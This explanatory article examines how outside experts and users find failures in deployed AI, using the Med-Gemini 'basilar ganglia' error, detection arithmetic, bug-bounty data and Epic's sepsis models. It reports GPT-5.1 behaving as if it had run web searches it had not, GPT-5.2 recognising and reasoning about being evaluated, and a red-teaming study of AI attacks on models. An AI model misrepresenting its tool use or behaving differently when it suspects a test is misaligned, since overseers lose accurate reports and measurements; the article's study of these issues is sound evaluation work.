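# How outside experts find failures in deployed AI, and whether formal reporting channels improve safety

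## What it means for an AI failure to be found from outside

AI developers test their systems before and after release, but other people find faults too. A doctor may notice an error in a model's report, a lawyer may discover that a case cited by a chatbot does not exist, and a hobbyist may find a flaw while experimenting with a new model for fun. *Outside discovery* means that someone the developer neither employs nor commissioned finds a flaw. Many of these finders are *domain experts*, whose knowledge of a field such as medicine or law lets them recognise a wrong output. Developers, security organisations and volunteers have set up forms, reward schemes and public databases to collect these findings. It is an open question how much these arrangements improve safety beyond what developers' own testing achieves.

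### The Med-Gemini case

Med-Gemini is a family of medical models that Google made by training its general-purpose Gemini models further on medical data. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (Yang, Xu et al., 2024) presented several versions, one of which wrote radiology reports directly from three-dimensional CT scans of the head. The paper included two sample reports, one labelled correct and the other incorrect. The report labelled correct contained the finding "old left basilar ganglia infarct". An infarct is tissue that has died from lack of blood. The brain has basal ganglia, which are deep structures that help control movement, and a basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem, but it has no basilar ganglia.

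Corrado and Barral (2024) used the same example in *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini*, the launch post on Google's research blog. They highlighted the finding in green as something the human radiologist had missed.

According to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), Bryan Moore, a neurologist and AI researcher, spotted the mistake after seeing the authors promote the paper. He flagged it to Google on LinkedIn and contacted authors directly. Google changed "basilar" to "basal" in the blog post without telling readers, and Google Health employees told Moore it was a typo. After Moore publicly complained about the silent edit, Google restored the original wording and added a caption saying that "basilar" is "a common mis-transcription" of "basal" that the model had learned from its training data, and that the meaning of the report is unchanged.

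The silent edit was arguably worse than the error, because the figure was meant to show the model's output and for a while it showed text the model had not written. Google more or less conceded this in a LinkedIn comment, agreeing that "it is important to showcase how the model actually operates".

The paper, however, still contained the error, with no note, when The Verge published its article in August 2025, fifteen months after the paper appeared. *Incident 1164* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists no later correction. Its only source is the Verge article, so August 2025 is the last date on which the paper's wording is certain. There was no technical barrier to a fix, because authors can replace a preprint whenever they like. *MedGemma Technical Report* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later Google medical model and shares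 several authors with the Med-Gemini paper, had reached its fourth version by April 2026.

Google's account of where the word came from is plausible. Yang and colleagues trained the CT model on 657,719 scans from three American hospital regions, paired with radiologists' written reports. Such reports contain many errors, especially when radiologists dictate them to software. Ringler, Goss and Bartholmai (2015), in *Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Radiology Reports Associated With Speech Recognition Software*, had 13 transcriptionists proofread 213,977 signed reports by 147 radiologists. They found errors in 9.7% of the reports, and in 1.9% an error that they judged serious enough to change how a reader would interpret the report. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of reports will probably learn some of their mistakes. Still, Google's caption doesn't include a count of how often "basilar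 ganglia" appears in the training data, and the word "typo" doesn't fit the explanation, because the model produced the phrase and nobody at Google mistyped it.

There is a separate dispute over whether the phrase matters. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines a medical hallucination as output that is factually wrong, illogical or unsupported by clinical evidence "in ways that could alter clinical decisions". By that definition, Google's claim that the meaning is unchanged implies that this was not a hallucination. A company spokesperson told The Verge that the system had spotted a real abnormality and had only used the wrong term for it.

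Several physicians and data scientists were more concerned. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thought the error was much more likely to be a hallucination than a typo. Jonathan Chen of Stanford's medical school did not decide between the two and worried more about how credible such a phrase sounds. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer of the hospital group Providence, said, "Two letters, but it's a big deal." Shah worried mainly that people would miss such errors and that the errors would then spread. At Providence, a clinician had once written "negative" for a pathology result that was positive for cancer, and an AI tool that read the notes kept repeating the mistake.

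Google's position on the single phrase has some merit. Most neurologists would guess what "basilar ganglia" meant, and since the report called the infarct old, no emergency treatment depended on the word. But the episode supports the critics' point about human review. None of the paper's more than 50 authors caught the error, and neither did the medical professionals who reviewed the paper before publication.

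### From recognition to repair

A finding like Moore's goes through up to five steps: recognition, reporting, triage, recording and repair. Many findings stop early.

*Recognition* is when someone sees that an output is wrong. It takes both knowledge and attention, and the people who wrote and reviewed the Med-Gemini paper were presumably attentive.

*Reporting* means telling somebody who can act. A *disclosure channel* is a published route for this, such as a form or an email address. Moore used LinkedIn and direct messages instead. Security researchers customarily follow *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the affected developers first and publishes after an agreed time or a fix. They also ask for *safe harbor*, a developer's promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith and within set rules. Moore didn't need this promise, having only read a published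 paper, but someone who tries to make a live product fail might.

In *triage*, the recipient sorts incoming reports by validity, severity and who should act on them. The *confirmation rate* is the share of reports that turn out to be real flaws of the kind sought, and it largely determines how much work triage takes. The validity of Moore's report was never in doubt, since anyone with an anatomy textbook could check it. Google and its critics disagreed about how severe the error was, and by treating it as a spelling mistake, Google also decided what sort of response the error would get.

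*Recording* a finding puts it where others can look it up. The AI Incident Database dated its entry to 6 May 2024, the date of the preprint, but the entry rests on a single news report from August 2025. Anyone searching the database before that August could not have found the report. The entry is also a bit rough. An automatic classifier filed the case under "lack of capability or robustness" and marked it as post-deployment, although Corrado and Barral had written that Med-Gemini was not a commercially available product. It also lists the preprint server that hosts the paper among the alleged developers and deployers.

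Repairing an AI failure can mean correcting the publications that contain the error or changing the model that made it. Google corrected its blog post, first badly and then well, but had not corrected the paper as of August 2025. The company told The Verge that it was "continually working to improve" its models. That statement is too general to show whether a newer version would still write "basilar ganglia".

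### Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents

People who work on AI failures come from different fields and use different terms. The broadest is *flaw*, which means any condition or behaviour of an AI system that breaks a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not harm has followed. "Basilar ganglia" clearly qualifies, even if no written Google rule forbids inventing anatomy, because offering a tool for writing radiology reports implies that the reports will name real body parts.

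An *incident* is a real event in which an AI system contributed to harm, loss or a policy violation. The Med-Gemini case is borderline under this definition. The AI Incident Database gave it an incident number, but the patients it lists as harmed are those "whose care could be affected", and the entry describes no actual injury. The case would not qualify if only harm counted, but it could qualify as a policy violation because Google published a false finding as a correct one.

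*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a survey of twelve existing reporting systems to propose a shared one, defines both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". It separates the terms by who uses them. Safety engineers, who think about accidents, write "hazard", while security workers, who think about attackers, write "vulnerability". In security work, a vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit. If a model misnames brain structures in a clinic where busy doctors skim its reports, that is a hazard in the engineer's sense, but it is hard to see how an attacker would exploit it. A report of this problem may therefore fit poorly into a form written for security researchers, even when the form's owner would want to know about it.

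### Who does the checking

The Med-Gemini paper contains a good deal of *internal evaluation*, which is testing that the developer does or commissions, before or after release, under its own control. For the CT reports, Yang and colleagues took 92 head and neck scans, 27 of them normal and 65 abnormal. A board-certified academic radiologist compared each AI report with the original human one, judging which captured more of the relevant findings and whether each would lead to correct care. The team found that 53% of the AI reports would have led to appropriate care, and only 17% were as good as the radiologist's report or better. Among the AI reports that would have led to the wrong care where the original would not, about half had missed something and the other half contained hallucinations, such as bleeds or cysts that were not there.

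Google's testing caught invented findings, but its grading scale had no separate mark for a wrong name that leaves the treatment unchanged. The 92 scans also came from the same hospital regions as the training data, so the training reports and the comparison reports could share local dictation habits. *External validation*, which measures a model's accuracy on data from places that took no part in building it, would have removed that overlap. The team did use outside datasets for some of its other tasks.

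The published examples went through a further review, and the reviewers were careful enough to catch problems subtler than a nonexistent body part. In the same paper, a clinician objected that a skin cancer was "a common cause" of a lesion, not "the most common cause" as the model had written. A radiologist noticed that the model had reported a chest measurement that doctors usually take from a side view, which the model did not have.

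In a planned outside audit, an auditor whom the developer does not control examines the system under a contract or a law, with the scope and access agreed beforehand. The line between this and internal evaluation can be unclear. Google's "trusted tester" programme for Med-Gemini, which let selected outsiders try the models, was partly planned outside testing, but Google chose the testers. The distinction depends on who chooses the questions and who can publish the answers. If a developer hires an independent radiologist to fill in the developer's own grading sheet, that is not an audit, because the developer still chose the questions.

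Moore had no contract, no agreed scope and no duty to look, which makes this an unplanned outside discovery. The finder in such a case may still be methodical. Judy Gichoya, a radiology professor at Emory University, showed Google's MedGemma model a patient's rib X-ray, gave the patient's age and sex, and asked what the image showed. The model diagnosed the problem. When Gichoya asked again without those details, the model described a normal chest, The Verge reported. A *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports within a stated scope, falls between an audit and an unplanned discovery because the developer sets the payment and the rules but does not pick the finders.

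This last kind of checking happens without anyone designing it, when a company publishes a paper or releases a product and some of the people who read or use it know things the company's staff do not. No one draws up a sample or sets aside a budget, and whole areas of use may go unexamined because no suitable person happened to look. A single find is also little help in estimating how often an error occurs, whereas the 92 graded scans at least allow an estimate. Developers still benefit. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, particularly when people use a system in settings its makers never considered, and that outsiders bring wider subject knowledge, new methods, independence and speed. Many people are in a position to find failures. Of 70 clinicians who answered a survey by Kim and colleagues, 91.8% had come across a medical hallucination,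 although people who have seen one are probably likelier to answer. Google did not pay for Moore's specialist reading. Corrado and Barral had written that the wider community of researchers and developers could help to make the model safer and more reliable, but the only means of contact in their post was a form for organisations that wanted to become research partners.

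## Why outsiders see failures that internal tests miss

Moore's find is a single case, so it can't show whether outsiders have a lasting advantage or Google was unlucky. There are four general reasons to expect one. People use a released system far more often than its developer tests it, some of them know the right answer, they work in conditions that tests don't reproduce, and they have different motives from the developer's for finding faults.

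### Far more uses than tests

According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a typical evaluation set contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in testing may therefore appear daily after release.

Suppose a failure occurs in a share p of uses, and testers run n independent tests in which it is just as likely to occur. One test misses it with probability 1 − p, and all n tests miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that it appears at least once is:

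1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 uses and a developer runs 10,000 tests. The developer has about a 9.5% chance of seeing the failure even once, so it will probably release the model without knowing about it. If people then use the model 10 million times, the failure will occur about 100 times. To have a 95% chance of seeing it before release, the developer would need to run about 300,000 tests.

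A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Even after 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be 3 in 10,000, which would produce 3,000 failures in 10 million uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise notes that finding no risks does not imply that the risks are low.

Some queries are much more likely to trigger a failure than others. Jones and colleagues give each query its own probability of failure, p, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p) terms. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The researchers measured these probabilities on a small test set, including for queries that had not yet produced a bad answer, and extrapolated from the ten highest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of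 their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Forecasting lets a developer learn more from a small test set, but the developer has to specify the behaviour first. Jones and colleagues could forecast how often a model would explain how to make chlorine gas because they had decided to look for it. Nobody at Google would have thought to forecast an error like "basilar ganglia", a brain structure that doesn't exist.

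### Knowing the right answer

A failure that occurs 100 times rarely produces 100 reports, because cases drop out at the recognition and reporting steps. If people use a system N times, the expected number of reports is:

N × p × r × q

Here r is the share of failures that someone recognises, and q is the share of recognised failures that someone reports. In the invented example, 10 million uses with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 produce about 100 failures. If q is 10% and the users are members of the public who recognise 2% of the failures, the developer can expect 0.2 reports, so it will most likely receive none. If the users are specialists who recognise 30%, it can expect three.

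Recognition and reporting can therefore limit discovery more than exposure does. With r at 2%, use would have to grow fifteenfold, to 150 million, to yield the same three reports. At the original 10 million uses, a thousand times the developer's 10,000 tests, the chance of receiving even one report is only about 18%. That is roughly double the chance that the tests would have caught the failure, and the comparison overstates the tests' chance because it assumes that testers recognise every failure they see.

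Measurements of r and q are scarce. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, provides one of the closer ones. Experts checked the system's output, in which the researchers had planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They also rarely revised their own ratings, even though they often seemed to have noticed that something was wrong. Checking was their task, so busy users probably recognise fewer errors. At the experts' rates, 10 million uses with 100 failures among them would produce about a million false alarms and 44 real catches.

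Expertise seems to raise r, although some of the evidence is slight. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a tool that drafts discharge notes for emergency department patients. An audit of 50 drafts found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians worked from that draft. Five deleted the fabrication, and the least experienced one left it in.

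The evidence on laypeople is stronger. In MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 non-experts rated medical answers written by doctors or by a language model. Physicians had already sorted the model's answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. The participants could not reliably tell the doctors' answers from the model's. The study's preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), adds that participants rated even the inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors' and were inclined to follow the harmful advice in them. For errors like these, r among the public may be close to zero.

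People without professional expertise can also have relevant knowledge. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) argues that ordinary users notice harmful behaviour because of their lived experience and the particular situations in which they use a system. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes search engines, review sites and translation systems in which users exposed problems that expert auditors had missed. A person's background can affect how serious a problem looks to them. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites an experiment in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than other people did.

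Failures may be most common among the people least able to spot them. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people who go to court without a lawyer write the prompts most likely to cause a model to make errors, and are the least equipped to notice those errors. This pattern would lower r. Suppose, again with invented figures, that laypeople and specialists use a system equally often, and that laypeople recognise 2% of the failures they encounter while specialists recognise 30%. If three quarters of the failures happen to laypeople, users will recognise only 9% of failures overall, not the 16% a developer might estimate by averaging the two rates.

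### Test conditions and real conditions

The detection formula assumes that a failure is as likely in a test as in use, which is often untrue. When a failure rarely occurs under test conditions, running more tests of the same kind won't help much.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) argue that developers' pre-release tests generally cover too little, rely on prompts chosen to be difficult or adversarial, and look like tests. To measure how recognisable the tests were, they showed records of GPT-5.2 conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Tests were often recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style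 question or a request to produce a file called "solution".

A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so the team also read the model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests, depending on the type of test. Alignment tests check whether a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the test will understate p.

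Developers can also misjudge who will use their system. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* points out that legal benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, tend to assume that a lawyer will write the prompt and check the answer, although companies increasingly justify legal AI as help for people who can't afford a lawyer. In medicine, the difference between testing and use may be the hospital, as with the Epic sepsis model, a warning system that did worse in an outside evaluation than its developer had reported.

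*Red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, is more flexible than a benchmark because testers can adapt to what they see. But *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that most red teaming examines the model alone and neglects the product around it, the people who use it and how these affect one another. Most testing is also in English. An outsider who encounters a failure at work is already using the product in a real workplace and in the language they work in.

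### Different incentives

Incentives may help explain why outsiders find failures that internal tests miss, though there is little direct evidence for this. An employee who finds a serious flaw shortly before a launch creates work and delay for colleagues, while an outsider who finds the same flaw may gain money or a reputation, or may want to protect a patient.

*Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside organisations, draws on earlier research into companies' efforts to make AI products fairer and safer. That research found that this work often falls to volunteers from marginalised groups and rarely advances their careers. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes a performance when an organisation has no process for turning findings into fixes. Both points suggest that companies may reward fault-finding too little. Neither shows that employees hide what they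 find, and the OpenAI paper is some evidence against that. It describes weaknesses in the industry's standard tests and reports that its own method had underestimated one kind of misbehaviour by a factor of 21.

Outsiders also have incentives that distort their search. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 bug bounty programmes on the platform HackerOne. Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of launch, then fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. New programmes drew researchers away from old ones because a fresh target has more bugs that are easy to find. Later finds paid more on average, but not enough to offset the falling odds of making one. An old, unfashionable product could therefore go largely unexamined even with a bounty on offer.

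### Estimating how many flaws nobody has found

If insiders and outsiders search separately, the overlap between their lists can give an estimate of how many flaws remain. Ecologists use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks. If the first list has n1 flaws, the second has n2, and m flaws appear on both, the estimated total is:

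n1 × n2 / m

Suppose a developer has found 60 flaws and outsiders have found 40, with 12 on both lists. The developer found 12 of the outsiders' 40, or 30%. If it has also found 30% of all flaws, there are 200 in total, since 60 is 30% of 200. Together the two lists contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different flaws, so 112 are still undiscovered.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a flaw more likely to be on the other. When both groups find the same easy flaws, the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 200 flaws, 50 of them easy to find. The developer finds 45 easy and 15 hard ones, and the outsiders find 36 easy and 4 hard ones. The lists are as long as before, but the overlap will be about 33, and the formula gives a total of about 73. This would suggest that only about six flaws were still undiscovered, when there were actually 133.

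When each group searches a different area, the estimate is too high instead of too low. For example, the same 200 flaws might be split evenly between two parts of a product. If the developer finds 55 in the first part and 5 in the second, while the outsiders find 4 and 36, the expected overlap is only 4. The formula then gives 600 flaws, three times the real number.

Both problems appear in data on web browsers. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 25,000 valid security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, and about 6,000 on Firefox. Around 9% of the vulnerabilities in the versions that ordinary people use had a second, independent finder. These repeat finds clustered soon after the first report. This suggests that only a limited number of flaws are easy to find, while harder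 ones may stay hidden for a long time, which would make the estimate too low.

But insiders and outsiders also found different things. Among Google's internal reports on Chromium, the most common weakness was a program reading or writing outside its allotted memory. Among outside reports, it was a program using memory it had already released. Of the outside reports, 78.9% concerned versions in general use, compared with 50.1% of the internal ones. These differences would make the estimate too high. With both errors present, the formula can't be used to tell which is larger, so the estimate is better treated as a rough check than as a count.

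With AI, it also isn't obvious when two reports describe the same flaw. A browser vulnerability usually has a location in the code, but two odd answers from a chatbot may or may not share a cause. Jung and Na (2026), in *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, used a computer to merge similar observations about chatbots, which cut the number by about 75%. The growth rate of the list of distinct issues depended heavily on how similar two observations had to be to count as one. In capture-recapture, strict matching shrinks the overlap and so tends to inflate the estimated total, while loose matching tends to do the opposite.

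### Many testers or a few skilled ones

The software developer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people look, any bug will be easy for someone to find. Maillart and colleagues tested a version of this idea on 35 programmes. The number of bugs found grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs. Each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of bugs in any one programme, and no one found most of them. Maillart and colleagues attribute this to each person's particular mix of skills and ways of thinking, which uncovers some bugs quickly and is then largely used up. They advise companies to recruit new people rather than work harder to keep those who have already done well.

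The exponent probably overstates how much crowds help. It comes from comparing different programmes, and a large, well-known company is likely both to attract more researchers and to have more bugs. It doesn't show what would happen if one company doubled its crowd.

Jung and Na come closer to that experiment, though with simulated people. They gave 32 AI agents different personalities, backgrounds and levels of expertise, then had each agent discuss 15 tasks with each of two chatbots and note any problems, for 960 conversations in all. The number of distinct issues grew as the number of agents to the power 0.69, so doubling the panel produced only about 1.6 times as many issues. The expert agents found problems in 114 categories and the novices in 60, although about half of the findings were serious in both groups.

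In one of their examples, a chatbot answered a question about a login error with standard advice, such as restarting the browser. The agent playing a chief technology officer scored the answer 0.4 out of 1 because it did not address an error code the agent had mentioned. The agent playing a student gave the same answer 0.8 and found it easy to follow.

Jung and Na conclude that the mix of a panel matters more than its size, though their control experiment complicates this a little. With 32 identical agents and no personas, the number of issues grew at nearly the same rate, with an exponent of 0.67. Repeated conversations alone therefore explain the shape of the growth curve, and variety mainly adds to what each conversation reveals. In a smaller test, agents with detailed personas made 47% more observations per session than agents with simple ones.

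A larger reason for caution is that Jung and Na, who both work for the company MPhora, did not check whether the recorded issues were real failures. Another is that a simulated expert has only the underlying model's knowledge. An AI agent playing a neurologist might well miss the error "basilar ganglia" for the same reason that another model made it.

None of this work compares a large, mixed crowd with a few highly skilled testers on the same AI system. The results support adding testers who differ from the current ones, and suggest that at least some of the new testers should be experts. Adding testers similar to the current ones helps less.

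### Hiring experts and reading usage logs

A developer could reply that it doesn't need outsiders for any of this. It can hire doctors and lawyers, and some developers already have doctors write their tests. It also has usage records that no outsider can match.

Hiring experts helps a developer recognize failures, but does little to increase its chance of encountering them. If 100 specialists each try 100 prompts, the developer still has 10,000 tests and the same 9.5% chance of encountering the failure in the earlier example. The developer also has to guess which specialists it needs. Majumdar and colleagues report that most employees who do red teaming have limited knowledge of law, ethics, history, language and culture, so they may guess poorly.

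Hired experts, too, usually follow instructions that affect what they find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions that ranged from "make the AI behave badly" to long lists of defined harms. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and had an AI attacker follow each one against five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Naming a risk very broadly or very precisely worked better than naming it in moderate detail. Instructions with examples were associated with more successful attacks, and those with explicit definitions of harm with fewer. The main experiment used a single AI model as the attacker, so human experts may respond differently. Still, a developer that writes the instructions partly determines which harms the exercise can reveal.

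Usage logs are a better way to test models because they address both exposure and realism. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next answer. Other models then searched the answers for misbehaviour. The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half after a release, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. These figures cover only the categories where the team could compare the two. The method's predictions of the rates themselves were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change.

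GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI had not been looking for this failure, and the team established only in hindsight that the method would also have caught it. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that developers can find only what they already have in mind.

However, the study left out logs from business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, companies that build on OpenAI's models through its API, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A hospital or law firm could easily fall into one of those groups. Simulations can also miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. By the detection formula, the chance of seeing it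 is again 9.5%.

Logs also do little to help reviewers recognise failures. The models that graded the answers checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools, and a separate automated search looked for new kinds. An AI grader can flag a false medical or legal statement only if it can detect the error, and the proof is often outside the conversation. A lawyer may not discover that a case doesn't exist until they look it up in a legal database, hours after closing the chat. Unless the lawyer comes back to complain, the conversation will look successful in the log.

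## How clinicians find failures in medical AI

To show that a medical AI system is wrong, clinicians need to know the right answer. If the system makes predictions about patients, clinicians can compare them with what later happened to those patients, as American hospitals did with a sepsis warning system made by the company Epic. If it gives advice, physicians can write up cases, agree on the correct advice for each, and put the cases to the system, as physicians at Mount Sinai in New York did with ChatGPT Health. Clinicians also publish accounts of individual patients, and psychiatrists have used these to draw attention to delusions linked to chatbots.

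### Epic's first sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't recognize sepsis while it is developing. Epic Systems, which supplied records software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems in 2021, built a model to warn doctors. The model updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. The company released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

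Epic reported an *area under the curve*, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The curve plots the share of sepsis cases caught against the share of other patients wrongly flagged as the alert threshold falls.

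Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019, and published the results in June 2021. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, which means it gave a randomly chosen stay with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen stay without it about 63% of the time.

The researchers also tested the model with alerts set to trigger at a score of 6 out of 100. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 33%. This is its *sensitivity*, the share of real cases that a test catches. The model flagged 6,971 stays, and 12% of those alerts were right. This share is called the *positive predictive value*, and it is much like the confirmation rate for reports of flaws. At that rate, staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Clinicians had already given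 timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the sepsis patients the model caught.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained why the two AUCs differed. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to detect cases that clinicians have already found. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic and the researchers defined the onset of sepsis differently.

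Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses better because it would produce fewer false alarms, Healthcare IT News reported. This answers only part of the criticism, because a higher threshold would also catch fewer cases, and the model was already missing two thirds of them. Changing the threshold also doesn't affect the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. The critics had used a threshold of 6, which *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes as Epic's recommended setting.

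Their study covered 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments in 2023. Sepsis followed within six hours in only 7.6% of the visits with an alert. Half of the sepsis patients who had an alert got it after the sepsis had begun. However, the paper is inconsistent about how many patients developed sepsis within six hours of an alert, giving the number as 550 in one place and 1,126 in another.

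Other hospitals also found weaknesses. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. A later study, announced by the University of Michigan (2024), found that the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. This supports Singh's explanation, because a model that relies on doctors' suspicions will have little information to use until doctors act.

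### The second version and its false alarms

Epic released a second version in 2022. It learns from a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, which requires signs of organ damage around the time of a suspected infection, and each hospital can retrain it on its own patients. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic began work on the new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, so the study's publication did not prompt the work, though the criticism may still have influenced the design.

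The best evidence on the new version comes from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which followed 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. Both versions scored the same patients. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the outside researchers largely confirmed the developer's figures.

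But all four health systems had first tuned the model on their own past patients, so they were not fully independent of its development. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided this by testing the untuned version at three Boston-area hospitals. They also got a good AUC, 0.86, when they measured it the usual way.

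But most of the alerts were still false. The clearest example is MetroHealth in Cleveland, which had the highest AUC of the four systems, 0.92. Wong and colleagues set the threshold there so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Its *specificity*, the share of patients without sepsis whom it correctly did not flag, was 96%. Sepsis occurred in 1.8% of the encounters they analysed. In 10,000 encounters, these rates would give roughly the following numbers:

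| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | 108 | 393 | 501 |
| No alert | 72 | 9,427 | 9,499 |
| Total | 180 | 9,820 | 10,000 |

Only 108 of the 501 alerts, about one in five, are right. The model wrongly flags 4% of patients without sepsis, but they outnumber patients with sepsis by about 55 to 1. If 20% of patients had sepsis and the other rates stayed the same, 1,200 of 1,520 alerts would be right, or 79%. The AUC would be 0.92 in both cases, because it is calculated from pairs of patients, one with sepsis and one without, and so doesn't depend on how common sepsis is.

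Across the four systems, the positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26%. These figures count each patient once, but the model can raise several alerts for the same person. Wong and colleagues judged individual scores by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. By that measure, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each true one.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting each patient once also inflates the AUC. For patients who develop sepsis, this method takes the highest score in the hours just before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis usually have short stays (a median of 4.7 hours in the Boston data), so the model has less time to raise a false alarm about them. When the researchers evaluated the model's scores hour by hour, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24.

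Many hospitals deal with this by muting further alerts for some hours after the first. In a simulation with an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct. Their figures may be unusually low, since Wong and colleagues tested tuned versions of the model and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for individual scores with a four-hour window.

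The result also depends on the definition of sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version on 198,494 encounters at nine Massachusetts hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. Across three standard definitions, the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. The definition, which Singh and Epic disputed, can therefore change the result substantially, but a difference of that size would not account for the whole gap between 0.63 and Epic's best figure of 0.83.

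Patient outcomes are not a fully independent standard for judging an alert, because the alert can influence them. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a clinician has taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though sepsis rates at their four sites did not change after the new version arrived. Silent testing, as in Massachusetts and Boston, avoids the problem.

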